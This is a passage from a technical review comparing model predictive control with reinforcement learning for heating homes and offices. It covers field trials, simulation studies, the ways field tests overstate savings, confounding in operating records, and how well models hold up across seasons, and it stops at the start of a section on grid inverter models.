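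Comfort was worse under RL, though perhaps because of how discomfort was penalized rather than because of RL itself. Practitioners usually accept a predicted dissatisfaction of up to 10%, and MPC averaged just below that. Every 12 hours, MPC searched for the lowest discomfort penalty that would keep the prediction under 10%, then scaled it by factors the engineers had tuned by hand. The RL controller's reward had a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour of discomfort, and a higher penalty might have kept the house warmer.

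The occupants' three complaints are also hard to interpret. The first came on the second day, when the house got cold before the controller learned to put more weight on comfort. The other two came three weeks later, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time of day.

The gap of two winters is also a weakness. The thermostat and MPC ran in the same winter, but any change in the household's habits or the heat pump's condition before RL ran in 2025 would make RL look better or worse. Because MPC and RL planned with the same heat-balance equations, the result doesn't show whether a neural world model would do better.

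### Three algorithms in a simulated house

Liebeskind and colleagues used an emulated house in Brussels, so they could give every controller identical weather. They compared MPC, using the five-temperature RC network described earlier, with two model-free RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). All three minimised electricity use plus weighted discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort limits for one hour.

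The table gives averages over three two-week test periods, at the largest of the 12 weights the team used for all three algorithms.

| Controller | Electricity | Discomfort | Time to fit or train | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reactive controller | 2.50 kWh/m² | 59.1 kelvin-hours | – | – |
| MPC | 2.16 kWh/m² | 6.5 kelvin-hours | 16 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| SAC | 2.11 kWh/m² | 13.1 kelvin-hours | 10.8 minutes | 22 microseconds |
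| DDPG | 2.13 kWh/m² | 14.3 kelvin-hours | 9.9 minutes | 22 microseconds |

All three used about 15% less electricity than the standard controller, and their usage differed by only about 2%. MPC caused about half as much discomfort as the learners, but all three kept discomfort low. Thirteen kelvin-hours in two weeks is equivalent to being one degree too cold for an hour a day, whereas the standard controller's total is equivalent to four hours a day. The learners were less consistent, since the discomfort they caused varied by almost half its average across five training runs.

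Comparing the controllers at only one weight is incomplete, because any of them can use more energy to provide more comfort. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore checked whether each controller could match or beat another's result on both energy and discomfort by using a different weight. They tested eight weights in each of the three periods, which gave 24 results per algorithm. MPC could match or beat 12 of SAC's results and 17 of DDPG's. SAC could match or beat seven of MPC's results, and DDPG could match or beat three.

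The results depended heavily on the weather. In the two cold periods, MPC could match or beat 9 of SAC's 16 results and 13 of DDPG's, while SAC could match or beat one of MPC's and DDPG none. In the mildest period, SAC could match or beat six of MPC's eight results. This is probably because a heat pump has little spare power in cold weather, so the heating's start time matters more, as in the preheating example.

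MPC also had better information than the learners. Besides its perfect forecasts for the next 24 hours, it had the Kalman filter's estimates of the wall and floor temperatures. The learners received forecasts of the weather and comfort limits for only five points in time, the last 12 hours ahead. They had no forecast of the heat from people and almost no past data from which to infer the wall temperature. Some of MPC's lead may therefore come from this extra information rather than from its planning method.

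MPC's model needed two weeks of data, whereas each learner trained on 1.2 million quarter-hour steps, equivalent to about 34 years in one house. Training took about ten minutes because the team ran 128 copies of the house in parallel on a powerful Nvidia chip. They had also tried up to 128 combinations of training settings for each algorithm at each weight.

An agent that needs 34 years of training has to learn in a simulator. Here the training simulator matched the test house to within 0.054 °C, but a simulator of a real building would have far larger errors. The MPC model also came from the same emulator it was tested on, so both methods had an easier task than they would in a real house.

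Once trained, a learner chooses an action about 180,000 times faster than MPC. This speed difference hardly matters in one house, where the slowest MPC decision took about six seconds. It could matter for a controller with a very cheap processor, or for a system with many more on/off decisions, since the worst-case time for MPC's search grows exponentially with the number of those decisions.

### Why the comparisons disagree

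Earlier studies rank the methods differently. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, MPC with a simplified thermal model beat three RL algorithms in an earlier study of the same Brussels house. In another comparison of homes that adjust their electricity use to help the grid, RL cut costs on average by 62% as much as MPC did. Over a year in the simulated office of Stoffel and colleagues, RL saved 7.1% of the energy, and various kinds of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4%. But RL beat a linear MPC controller in systems that combine several forms of energy. Mulayim and colleagues describe a comparison in a commercial test building where a data-driven form of MPC saved just over 50% and RL saved 48%.

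Differences in forecast accuracy explain part of the disagreement. RL did better in the study of combined energy systems, which used realistic, imperfect predictions. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that MPC's advantage depends on how accurate its model and predictions are.

The preheating example shows why. Suppose the forecast is 3 °C outdoors, but the overnight temperature is actually 0 °C. The optimiser calculates that four hours at 12 kW will take the house from 18 to 20 °C, so it starts heating at 03:00 instead of 01:00. By 07:00, the house has reached only 19.6 °C. An RL agent trained with equally unreliable forecasts could have learned to start earlier as a precaution. An engineer can also give MPC a safety margin, but someone has to choose its size.

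The tuning of the comfort weight can matter even more. When Liebeskind and colleagues raised the weight from 2 to 100, SAC used 47% more electricity and DDPG 33% more. With both at a weight of 2, SAC used about 2% less energy than MPC, but SAC at 100 used over 40% more than MPC at 2. The earlier studies each handled comfort differently for MPC and RL, so their results mix the effect of the algorithm with the effect of this choice. In the Brussels house, replacing the weight of 2 with strict comfort limits raised energy use by 7 to 33%.

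Researchers may also spend more time tuning the method they are proposing than the methods they compare it with. Liebeskind and colleagues searched unusually thoroughly for good settings for their learners. In the ADAPT study, by contrast, the MPC controller that came last could consider only 48 plans at each step.

Finally, a saving depends on the controller it is measured against. If a new controller keeps the illustrative house at an average of 19 °C, the house needs 9.5 kW of heat, which is 9.5% less than with a thermostat fixed at 21 °C, 5% less than with one fixed at 20 °C, and 2.6% less than with a timetable that averages 19.5 °C.

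A weak baseline doesn't change the ranking of two controllers in the same trial, but it distorts comparisons between trials. For example, *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Kathirgamanathan and Mangina, 2021) reports that a SAC agent cut a simulated office's energy costs by 9.7% in a one-week test, compared with the office's default rules. Luo and colleagues' agent saved 9% and 13% of the energy in real buildings, compared with rules that engineers had tuned for the trials. The second result is more impressive, although the percentages are similar.

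### How field tests overstate savings

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed 104 papers describing 206 field tests and found that 71% of the papers used methods that could make the savings unreliable. Only 9% of the papers report confidence intervals, so few give readers a way to judge how reliable the savings are.

In 54 of the tests, the researchers measured the new controller in the real building but only simulated the old one. In both homes and commercial buildings, these tests showed higher average savings than those with a measured baseline, although there were too few for a reliable statistical test. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that simulation errors partly explain the difference, because they are often as large as the 10 to 20% that advanced control typically saves. If a simulation overestimates the old controller's energy use by 10%, a new controller that saves nothing will appear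 to save 9%. Researchers also tune these simulations by hand and have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to make the old controller look bad.

Short tests also show higher savings. In homes, cost savings averaged 57% in tests of less than a week and 22% in longer ones. The likely cause is heat stored in the structure. In Dierking and colleagues' model of the Indiana house, the air, walls and other material store 24.6 kWh for every degree. If a controller leaves such a house one degree cooler at the end of a test than at the start, it has used 24.6 kWh of stored heat that the next controller will have to replace. If the house needs 240 kWh of heat a day, as the illustrative house does at 20 °C, this looks like a 10% saving in a one-day test but only 0.3% in a 30-day test.

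The best-documented problem is that some researchers control a few rooms and ignore the rest of the building. Commercial tests of this kind reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% when the controller ran the whole building, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.004).

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculate the error for an example in which a new controller runs one room, a quarter of a small building, and the old controller keeps the rest at a constant temperature. For each degree of temperature difference, 45 watts flow between the room and the outdoors, and 90 watts flow between the room and the rest of the building. If the new controller lowers the room's temperature by 1 °C, the room's heater supplies 135 watts less. But heaters in the neighbouring rooms have to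 supply 90 watts more, so the whole building saves only 45 watts, a third of what the room's own meter shows.

When energy prices change slowly, the general rule is

overstatement ÷ true saving = heat flow per degree to other rooms ÷ heat flow per degree to the outdoors

which in this case is 90/45, or 200%. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated the building over five cold days with changing electricity prices. The cost of heating the controlled room fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. Heating the other rooms cost $1.21 more, so the building saved just $0.62, or 1.5% of its total bill of $40.66.

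A room with no outside walls, floor or roof is the extreme case. If prices are steady, any heat saved there has to come from other rooms, so the true saving is zero. The field review included 46 commercial-building papers that covered only part of a building, and none of them corrected for heat flowing between rooms.

Khabbazi and Kircher's correction needs only room temperatures and estimates of how easily heat passes through each wall. The wall estimates can be hard to obtain, and nobody has yet tested the correction in a real building. It also doesn't apply to reductions in peak demand.

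Khabbazi and colleagues removed the tests with simulated baselines, most of those that covered only part of a building or took place in small test chambers, and those that lasted less than a week. In the 53 remaining tests, homes saved an average of 22% on energy and 16% on cost, while commercial buildings saved 15% and 13%. Longer tests count for more in these averages. Individual results ranged from using 0.4% more energy to using 60.4% less, so an average is a poor guide to what one building will save.

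Most of this evidence comes from MPC, since fewer than 20 of the 104 papers tested RL. Two-thirds of the MPC papers used linear models, usually RC networks, while researchers testing RL most often trained their agents on neural networks. A higher average for MPC could therefore reflect the planning method, the physical equations or the buildings. The two longest tests show no large gap between RL and MPC. RL cut a mixed-use building's energy use by 13 to 14% in a year-long test in Nashville. MPC cut costs by 11.7% over a year at a California convenience store, where it also managed refrigeration and a battery.

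### How much engineering work each approach takes

The clearest difference in the Indiana trial was in labour, though the estimates are partly guesswork. The MPC project took about 190 days of a doctoral student's time. About 150 of those went into work that the team wouldn't have to repeat for another house, such as setting up the database and software. Fitting the models took another 20 days, tuning 10 and maintenance 10. The RL controller took 45 days, but it reused the MPC project's infrastructure and its measurements of the heat pump's efficiency, so the two totals aren't comparable.

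Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up control in a new house with existing operating records takes nine days for MPC and six for RL. Both totals include four days for sensors and the connection to the thermostat, leaving five days of control work for MPC and two for RL. The two-day figure comes from setting up the RL controller in a simulated house, so a real house might well take longer.

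The RL controller also used physical equations, but it saved time because software fitted all its parameters together, while the MPC engineers fitted theirs in stages. An MPC project could save much of that time too by using automatic fitting, such as the 12-minute method of Raisch and colleagues. However, rushing can make the model less accurate. When the Indiana team reused its MPC fitting code for summer cooling in the same house, deployment took only two days, but the model wasn't accurate enough to match the winter savings.

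RL also required extra maintenance. Communication or measurement failures interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total, and each took half a day to two days to fix. Such failures do more harm to a controller that learns during operation. If the software records a command as carried out when the thermostat never received it, the controller learns from an action that didn't happen.

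Larger buildings take more work, and much of it has little to do with the model. Khabbazi and colleagues cite an MPC project on two office floors in Berkeley, California, that took 239 person-days, including 79 to develop the model and connect it to the rest of the system. Even if a learned model had taken no time to make or connect, 160 days of preparation, programming, commissioning and maintenance would have remained. It is hard to know how typical this is, because only 13 of the 104 papers discuss costs or labour.

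Neither approach is cheap enough yet for a single home. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time in the United States could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save in several years. At that price, the labour to set up RL would cost over $6,000 and the labour to set up MPC over $9,000, so the energy savings might never repay even the cheaper option.

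## Whether operating data show what an action will do

The labour estimates for the Indiana house assume a new house already has operating records. A model trained on such records may forecast indoor temperature well, but the records may contain almost no information about what would happen if the controller acted differently.

Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, separates two kinds of prediction. A factual prediction covers the actions that the old controller really took, and an interventional prediction covers actions it could have taken instead. A planner compares actions by their effects:

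effect of a change = predicted temperature with the new action − predicted temperature with the old one

Operating records contain only one outcome for each hour, so an ordinary accuracy test checks only factual predictions.

### What a constant temperature hides

Suppose a thermostat keeps the illustrative house at exactly 20 °C for a month. The temperature never changes, so the term C dT/dt in the heat balance is zero, which leaves

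Q = (20 − T_out)/R

We can still calculate R from the records. The heating delivers 10 kW when it is 0 °C outside and 7.5 kW when it is 5 °C, so each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors requires half a kilowatt, and R must be 2 °C per kW. But C has dropped out of the equation, so a house with twice the heat capacity would produce exactly the same records. A model that always predicted an indoor temperature of 20 °C would have no error.

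When the heating stops, the illustrative house cools by about 1.5 °C in the first hour and the heavier one by about 0.8 °C. To let the house cool overnight and reheat it by morning, a controller must identify which of the two houses it is controlling.

Engineers call variation in the actions "excitation" if it is large and irregular enough to reveal what the actions do. In Google's chiller trials, the old controller's records contained too little excitation, so networks trained on them predicted nearly the same result for every action.

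### When more heating goes with a colder room

Real thermostats let the temperature move a little, and these small movements can mislead a learner. Suppose the thermostat adds 10 kW of heating for every degree the room is below 21 °C. During long spells of steady weather, the illustrative house settles at these values:

| Outdoor temperature | Heating | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 10.0 kW | 20.00 °C |
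| 5 °C | 7.6 kW | 20.24 °C |
| 10 °C | 5.2 kW | 20.48 °C |

Each extra kilowatt of heating goes with a room temperature 0.1 °C lower. A model trained on only the last two columns would predict that heating cools the house. Cold weather both cools the room and makes the thermostat heat more, and statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Confounding is especially hard to correct in a building because the controller chooses its action based on the temperature it is meant to control. This is known as closed-loop confounding.

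Adding the outdoor temperature to the training data doesn't solve the problem here, because two different equations fit every row:

T = T_out + 2Q

T = 21 − Q/10

The first equation is the heat balance of a house at a steady temperature, in which an extra kilowatt of heating eventually warms the room by 2 °C. The second is a rearrangement of the thermostat's control rule. Both have zero prediction error, so training could produce either one or a mixture of the two. A planner that used the second equation would respond to a cold room by turning the heating down.

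Changing the thermostat's target exposes the mistake. If the occupants lower the target in the rule from 21 °C to 19 °C, the house settles at 18.1 °C with about 9 kW of heating when it is 0 °C outside. The first equation predicts this, but the second predicts 20.1 °C.

### A test with paired simulations

Wang measured how often this matters by running EnergyPlus simulations in pairs. Each pair had the same weather and occupants, but in one simulation the setpoint was 1 to 3 °C higher or lower for part of the day, so any difference in temperature was caused by that change. Wang tested heating in Chicago's cold climate and cooling in Phoenix's hot climate.

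The models included a foundation model, which is a large neural network already trained to forecast many kinds of time series, and an RC network fitted to ordinary operating records. Wang's own model, ThermoForce, uses the foundation model to forecast how the building would behave without heating or cooling, then adds their effect with a small component with 195 trainable parameters. In this component, heating can only warm a room and cooling can only cool it.

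| Model | Forecast error, Chicago | Effect error, Chicago | Forecast error, Phoenix | Effect error, Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, ignoring actions | 0.82 °C | 1.44 °C | 0.75 °C | 0.64 °C |
| Foundation model, given actions and weather | 0.82 °C | 0.91 °C | 0.75 °C | 0.33 °C |
| RC network from ordinary records | 0.76 °C | 1.36 °C | 1.39 °C | 0.64 °C |
| ThermoForce | 0.82 °C | 0.75 °C | 0.75 °C | 0.25 °C |

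In Chicago, the RC network made the best forecasts and got the direction of the effect right 93% of the time. But its error in the size of the effect was almost as large as that of a model that ignores the heating, so an owner who chose a model by its forecast error would have chosen the wrong one.

The RC network probably predicted that cooling does almost nothing. Wang reports instead that it predicted the effect with the wrong sign, because it got the direction right only 1% of the time in Phoenix. But a model that predicts no effect also fails on direction, since zero has no direction, and the foundation model that ignores actions scores 0% for this reason. The RC network's effect error matches that model's to three decimal places, whereas predicting a large effect in the wrong direction would have produced a larger error. If so, a planner using the RC network would have no reason to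 run the cooling.

The paper's summary overstates the result in two other ways. It says that the model with the best forecasts predicted an effect with the wrong sign, but the best forecasts came from Chicago and the wrong sign came from Phoenix, where the same method forecast worst. It also says that giving the foundation model data on actions and weather made its predicted effects worse, but the published errors fell by more than a third in Chicago and by almost half in Phoenix.

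### Getting the missing information

The most direct remedy is a deliberate test in which software switches the heating between two levels at irregular times that do not depend on the weather or the room, so that nothing else in the records follows the same pattern. In the illustrative house, an extra kilowatt for an hour changes the temperature by only 0.15 °C, which sensor noise could hide. Switching off 10 kW for an hour changes it by 1.5 °C, which is easy to measure, but occupants could easily feel it. Raisch and colleagues say that such tests are often infeasible in occupied buildings because of the discomfort and extra cost, and prefer methods that do not need them.

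Night setbacks provide excitation with less disruption, because many occupants already lower the thermostat at night. The temperature then falls in the evening and rises in the morning, and these changes can be used to estimate the building's heat capacity. But a setback that starts at the same time every night coincides with people going to bed and switching things off. Moving it by an hour or two on some nights would help to separate these effects.

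Shieh and Fu's controller gets similar variation from ordinary operation because it lets the temperature drift when the offices are empty and reheats them before people return. It updates its model from the resulting data, with a memory of about a week.

The constant fan settings in Yang and colleagues' training data also interrupt the feedback, because the fans can't react to the temperatures the model is learning to predict. Holding the fans constant is easy in a simulator, but in an occupied office it would mean repeatedly suspending control.

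Sometimes a more careful analysis can extract the effect from existing records. Wang describes a method with two stages, which works like this in the illustrative house:

1. The hours with the heating off show that the house loses 7.4% of its temperature difference from outdoors each hour. Without heating, it would therefore cool from 20 to 18.5 °C.
2. In an hour with 12 kW of heating, the house instead reaches 20.3 °C. The heating has added 1.8 °C, or 0.15 °C per kilowatt-hour.

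Fitting everything at once might attribute the steady temperature to the house itself and estimate that the heating has no effect. The first stage prevents this, but it needs enough hours with the heating off, and there may be too few in a cold January because a heat pump may run continuously.

ThermoForce also learns from pairs of test runs with the same weather and different actions. Subtracting one run from the other removes what they share. Wang found that one to three days of such tests were enough. In a real house, no one can repeat the same day's weather, so an engineer would have to compare similar days, and differences in the weather would add error.

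Knowing how the old controller works can also help. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) analyses a heat exchanger whose controller responds in proportion to the temperature error. It argues that engineers can work out how easily heat passes through the exchanger without disturbing the target or the incoming temperature. They need to know that the controller's response is proportional, but not how strong it is. The supporting tests are simulations.

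### Fixing the direction in advance

Engineers can also design a neural network so that more heating always raises the temperature it predicts. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, using more than three years of data from a flat in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Their models predicted the temperature of one bedroom up to three days ahead in 15-minute steps. In the physically consistent model, a neural network handles sunshine and the time of day, while a simple heat balance handles heating, cooling and heat loss. They compared it with an ordinary recurrent network, which learned everything from data.

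The ordinary network fitted the training data much better than the other model, with an average squared error of 0.76 on the team's scale against 1.91. On data the models hadn't seen, it was slightly worse, at 2.17 against 1.78. An engineer could not have told from these errors how the network responded to actions. In one example, it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

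The team then gave the physically consistent network a recorded stretch of winter data and varied the heating, applying all of it, one half, the other half, or none. The predicted temperature rose above the unheated prediction as soon as heating began, and the gap slowly closed after heating stopped. An RC network behaved similarly. The physically consistent network was more accurate over long periods, with an average error of 0.88 °C after three days, compared with 1.48 °C for the RC network. After one hour, the RC network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.19 °C compared with 0.31 °C.

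These tests support the direction of the effect more than its size. Nobody measured the real flat's temperature with half the heating, so the team couldn't check those predictions. The network's heat-balance coefficients started from rules of thumb, such as full heating warming the room by 1 °C in two hours, and the model could become much worse if they started from unrealistic values. The neural network also takes the time of day as an input. If the heating usually comes on at 6 a.m., training could attribute some of the morning's warming to the hour and underestimate the heating's effect. The model doesn't guarantee anything about the effect of sunshine either, because the neural network handles it.

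Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, extended the method to several rooms and reported 17 to 35% better accuracy than other physically consistent methods. It is less clear how much the fixed direction matters in operation. Mulayim and colleagues list two trials in Dübendorf. A 30-day trial with a physically consistent network saved 26 to 32% of the energy, and a five-day trial with an ordinary recurrent network saved 27%. The heating systems differed, so the trials don't show which kind of network is better, but an agent can evidently do well after training on a network without a fixed direction.

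### What the Indiana controllers learned

The Indiana trial provides an accidental comparison of informative and uninformative records. The data for the MPC controller included night setbacks, whereas the data for the RL controller had mostly constant setpoints. Mulayim and colleagues think this probably made the RL model harder to fit. Both controllers used the same equation, with one thermal resistance to the outdoors and another to the deep material of the house, but they started the trial with different values:

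| Fitted value | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the outdoors | 2.04 °C/kW | 1.07 °C/kW |
| Resistance to the deep material | 1.06 °C/kW | 1.07 °C/kW |
| Heat capacity | 6.5 kWh/°C | 4.8 kWh/°C |
| Temperature of the deep material | 20.6 °C | 26.25 °C |

The team found the similarity of the two sets reassuring, but the house loses heat to the outdoors almost twice as fast in the RL model as in the MPC model. The RL model compensates with deep material at 26.25 °C, which acts like a permanent heater and supplies 5.8 kW when it is 20 °C indoors. Leaving aside sunshine and other gains, the house needs the same amount of heating in both models when it is about 8 °C outside, so the models would be hard to tell apart using records from mild weather at a steady indoor temperature. At −10 °C outside, the house needs 22 kW in the RL model and 14 kW in the MPC model. Some of the deep material's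 imaginary heat may stand in for heat from people and appliances, which have no term in the RL model.

The team tried several training settings for the RL model and checked each result by simulating an hour with the heating fully on. Some of the models that predicted temperature best seriously understated how much this would warm the house, so the team chose a model with a higher error, 0.64 °C, that closely imitated the old thermostat's actions. The check is useful because it needs no new data, only a rough idea of what an hour of full heating should do.

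Learning during the trial didn't correct the model. The estimated thermal resistance to the outdoors fell further, to about 0.9 °C/kW. The effective solar area started near zero and became negative. With an area of −1 m², for example, the model would predict that sunshine of 0.5 kW/m² removes 0.5 kW of heat from the house.

Mulayim and colleagues suggest two causes. The controller never varied its actions to gather information, and the power it planned often differed from what the heat pump used, because the thermostat stopped the heating early. Suppose the agent plans 12 kW for an hour in the illustrative house, but the thermostat stops the heating after 30 minutes. The house ends the hour at 19.4 °C instead of 20.3 °C. If the software records the planned 12 kWh, each kilowatt-hour seems to have added 0.07 °C, half the true effect. If the thermostat tends to stop early on sunny days, the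 trained model might treat sunshine as the cause of the missing warmth, although the trial doesn't establish that this happened.

The team recommends discarding data in which the planned and actual actions differ. They also suggest adding the thermostat's behaviour to the model, so that the agent can predict how its setpoints will affect the heat pump.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Despite this model, the RL controller cut electricity use by about a fifth, though much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, which doesn't require an accurate model. The controller also took a new temperature reading and replanned every hour, so its errors had little time to build up. Because it sent the thermostat a target temperature, the thermostat could correct some of the controller's mistakes about power.

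The model also correctly predicted that heating warms the house. With the starting values, an extra kilowatt of heat for an hour raises the predicted temperature by 0.17 °C, compared with 0.14 °C in the MPC model. Replanning can correct an error of this size, but not an error in direction. If a model predicts that heating cools the house, the controller will turn the heating down when the room is cold, then turn it down again an hour later when the room is colder.

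A wrong model is good enough for a task if its errors don't change which action looks best. A wrong heat capacity does no harm when a controller only keeps the temperature constant, but it matters for preheating. If the model uses a heat capacity C of 4.8 instead of the correct 6.5, it predicts that 12 kW will warm the house from 18 to 20 °C in just under four hours, but after four hours the house has reached only 19.6 °C.

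In Shieh and Fu's simulations, different modelling errors affected different outcomes. When they stopped the model from updating, almost all the loss in performance was in comfort, and energy use fell slightly. When they kept the updates but replaced the floor-plan values with generic ones, almost all the loss came from higher energy use and carbon emissions.

### Whether robust agents need a causal model

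A causal model describes which things affect which others, so it can predict the result of changing one of them from outside. The thermostat's rearranged rule isn't a causal model of the house, even though it fits the records perfectly. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can make good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings. Their main assumptions are:

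- Each variable has a finite number of possible values, and the best decision depends on how likely those values are.
- The agent's decision affects its reward but doesn't affect the surroundings.
- The agent does well after any local change, meaning one that alters a variable without depending on the others, and after any random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has happened.

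An agent that buys a house's electricity a day in advance roughly fits the second assumption, because its purchase affects the bill but not how much electricity the house needs. An experimenter could tell the agent that someone will lock the thermostat at 18 °C with probability p and at 22 °C otherwise. As p rises, the agent eventually switches from a large purchase to a small one. The value of p at which it switches depends on how strongly the thermostat setting affects demand, so the experimenter can use it to learn about that effect. By repeating this with other changes, the experimenter can reconstruct the causes of everything that influences the agent's reward.

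If the agent always makes the best decision, the reconstruction is exact in almost every environment. If it falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causes may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

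A heating controller doesn't meet the second assumption, because its actions change the temperature on which its reward depends. Richens and Everitt expected that their proof could be extended to such cases, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended it. The robustness requirement is a bigger obstacle to applying the result, because most building controllers have to cope with new weather and different occupants, but not with every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will have learned less of the causal model.

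The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it in training. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data are compatible with several. The heat balance and the thermostat's rule fit the steady thermostat records equally well, so a larger network or more months of the same data wouldn't help the agent distinguish them. It needs data from a night setback or a deliberate test, or an engineer's prior knowledge that heating warms a house.

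## Whether predictions hold in new conditions and under optimisation

A model that has correctly learned in October how heating affects a house can still be wrong in January. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. It happens in buildings whenever the season changes, a tenant moves out or an owner replaces the boiler. A new controller also causes distribution shift, because it takes actions that the old controller never took.

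### From summer to winter

Yang and colleagues tested how well ADAPT, their diffusion model with a heat-balance penalty, forecasts across seasons in the simulated Hebei office. They trained it on summer data and tested it on winter data, then did the reverse. They compared it with the same diffusion model without the penalty, the type of sequence network used in their earlier world model, and a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and generates forecasts from them.

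Their main measure is the typical error as a percentage of the average value:

relative error = √(average squared error) / average measured value × 100%

| Relative error | ADAPT | ADAPT without physics | Sequence network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, summer to winter | 11.6% | 16.1% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| Room temperature, winter to summer | 6.8% | 9.6% | 34.0% | 38.2% |
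| Return temperature, summer to winter | 4.6% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Return temperature, winter to summer | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.1% | 21.3% |

The percentages are useful for ranking the four models but not for judging whether any of them is accurate. Yang and colleagues don't define the average in the denominator. If it were 20 °C, an error of 11.6% would be 2.3 °C, which is very poor for a forecast of the next 15 minutes. In the illustrative house with 2 kW of surplus heat, using the last reading as the forecast would give an error of less than 0.1 °C. The team may have calculated the errors on rescaled data. A percentage error in temperature also depends on the scale. An error of 2 °C is 10% of 20 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same error is 3.6 °F, or about 5% of 68 °F.

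The physics penalty reduced the room-temperature error by 28% in both directions. But the diffusion model already had most of its advantage over the other two models without physics, so the type of network mattered more than the heat balance. This could not have been predicted from the team's tests in familiar conditions, where the earlier controller, which used a sequence network, did as well as ADAPT's.

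A change of season is especially hard in this office because the fan units receive chilled water in summer and hot water in winter. The summer data only include examples of a faster fan cooling the room, but in winter a faster fan warms it. In ADAPT's heat balance, the fan's effect is proportional to the difference between the water and room temperatures, so it switches from cooling to heating when the water is hotter than the room. This probably explains part of the benefit. The heat balance can't predict when people will arrive, though, and in the winter-to-summer test all four models got the number of occupants right only 75 to 77% of the time.

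A penalty weight of 0.2 gave the lowest average error in the winter-to-summer test and also the lowest room-temperature error, 6.8%. With a weight of 1, the room-temperature error was 9.3%, almost as high as with no penalty. Without the limit on d_i, the heat balance's correction term, it was 9.6%, about the same as for a model with no physics.

Yang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 from these test results. An owner with only winter records can't do that, because they have no summer data yet. The summer-to-winter results are the fairer test because they don't seem to have influenced the choice.

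Yang and colleagues report that ADAPT also gave the best balance of energy, comfort and smooth operation in control tests after a change from winter to summer, and more savings and fewer temperature violations when they moved the model between Stockholm and Arizona. All these tests were simulations, and the office simulator uses much the same heat balance as the penalty. The Stockholm and Arizona tests are better evidence that an approximate heat balance helps in a new climate, because they used EnergyPlus, which has its own, more detailed equations.

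### What a good fit leaves open

A physical model should have an advantage in new conditions, because the same thermal resistance (R) applies at 10 °C and at −10 °C. But engineers have to estimate R, and the usual standard for a good fit allows errors that a controller can't always tolerate.

ASHRAE's Guideline 14 sets tolerances for deciding whether a simulation matches a building's measured energy use. With monthly data, the total may be off by up to 5% and the relative error, calculated much as above, may be up to 15%. With hourly data, the limits are 10% and 30%. Percentages make more sense for energy than for temperature, because zero energy means the building used none.

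In the preheating example, the engineer set R to 2 for a house whose true R was 1.8. At 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, the model predicts that the house needs 10 kW, while the real house needs 11.1 kW. The prediction is 10% too low, which is exactly Guideline 14's hourly limit for error in total energy. So a model that causes heating to start four hours too late could still count as calibrated, and its heat capacity could be off by even more. ASHRAE wrote the guideline for measuring energy savings, and a supplier who says that a model meets it has not shown that the model is good enough to control a building.

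Quite different sets of parameters can also fit the same records equally well. The illustrative house loses 0.5 kW for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. A detailed simulator divides this loss between the walls and air leakage. One engineer might enter 0.35 for the walls and 0.15 for leakage, and another might enter 0.25 for each. In calm weather the two models predict the same energy bills and temperatures.

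On a windy night that increases leakage by half, the first model predicts that the house needs 11.5 kW to stay at 20 °C, and the second predicts 12.5 kW. The heater can deliver 12 kW, so the house stays warm in the first model but slowly cools towards 19.2 °C in the second. Halving the heat loss through the walls saves 35% of the heating in the first model and 25% in the second, so the two models would also lead to different advice about insulation. More detail tends to make the problem worse, because in a simulator with hundreds of inputs, many more combinations of values produce the same bill.

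The disagreement on the windy night comes from wrong parameters, because the right division of the losses would make the model correct in both calm and windy weather. If a model has no term for wind, the problem is in the equations, and no value of R is right on every night. An engineer can correct wrong parameters with better data, but fitting a wrong equation to more data only produces a different compromise between nights.

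Faults and altered equipment can cause either problem. If a heat pump loses refrigerant and delivers 9 kW instead of 12, one number in the model is out of date. Until someone corrects it, the controller will plan to reach 20 °C with a heater that can't warm the house above 18 °C. If the damper that admits outdoor air sticks open, the house loses more heat while the fan is running, say 0.625 kW per degree instead of 0.5. Software that keeps refitting the model to daytime data will lower R from 2 to 1.6, which corrects its daytime predictions. But when the fan stops at night, the true R returns to 2. The refitted model then predicts that the unheated house will cool from 20 to 11.2 °C in six hours, when it will really cool to 12.6 °C. Changing R has hidden an error in the equations, so the technician gets no warning that the damper is stuck.

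### Grid models that missed real disturbances

The largest public record of explicit models failing in service comes from the North American grid. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their power into the grid's alternating current. When a short circuit, or fault, disturbs the voltage, the inverter's software determines whether the plant keeps running. Grid planners simulate these faults in advance using a model of every large plant.

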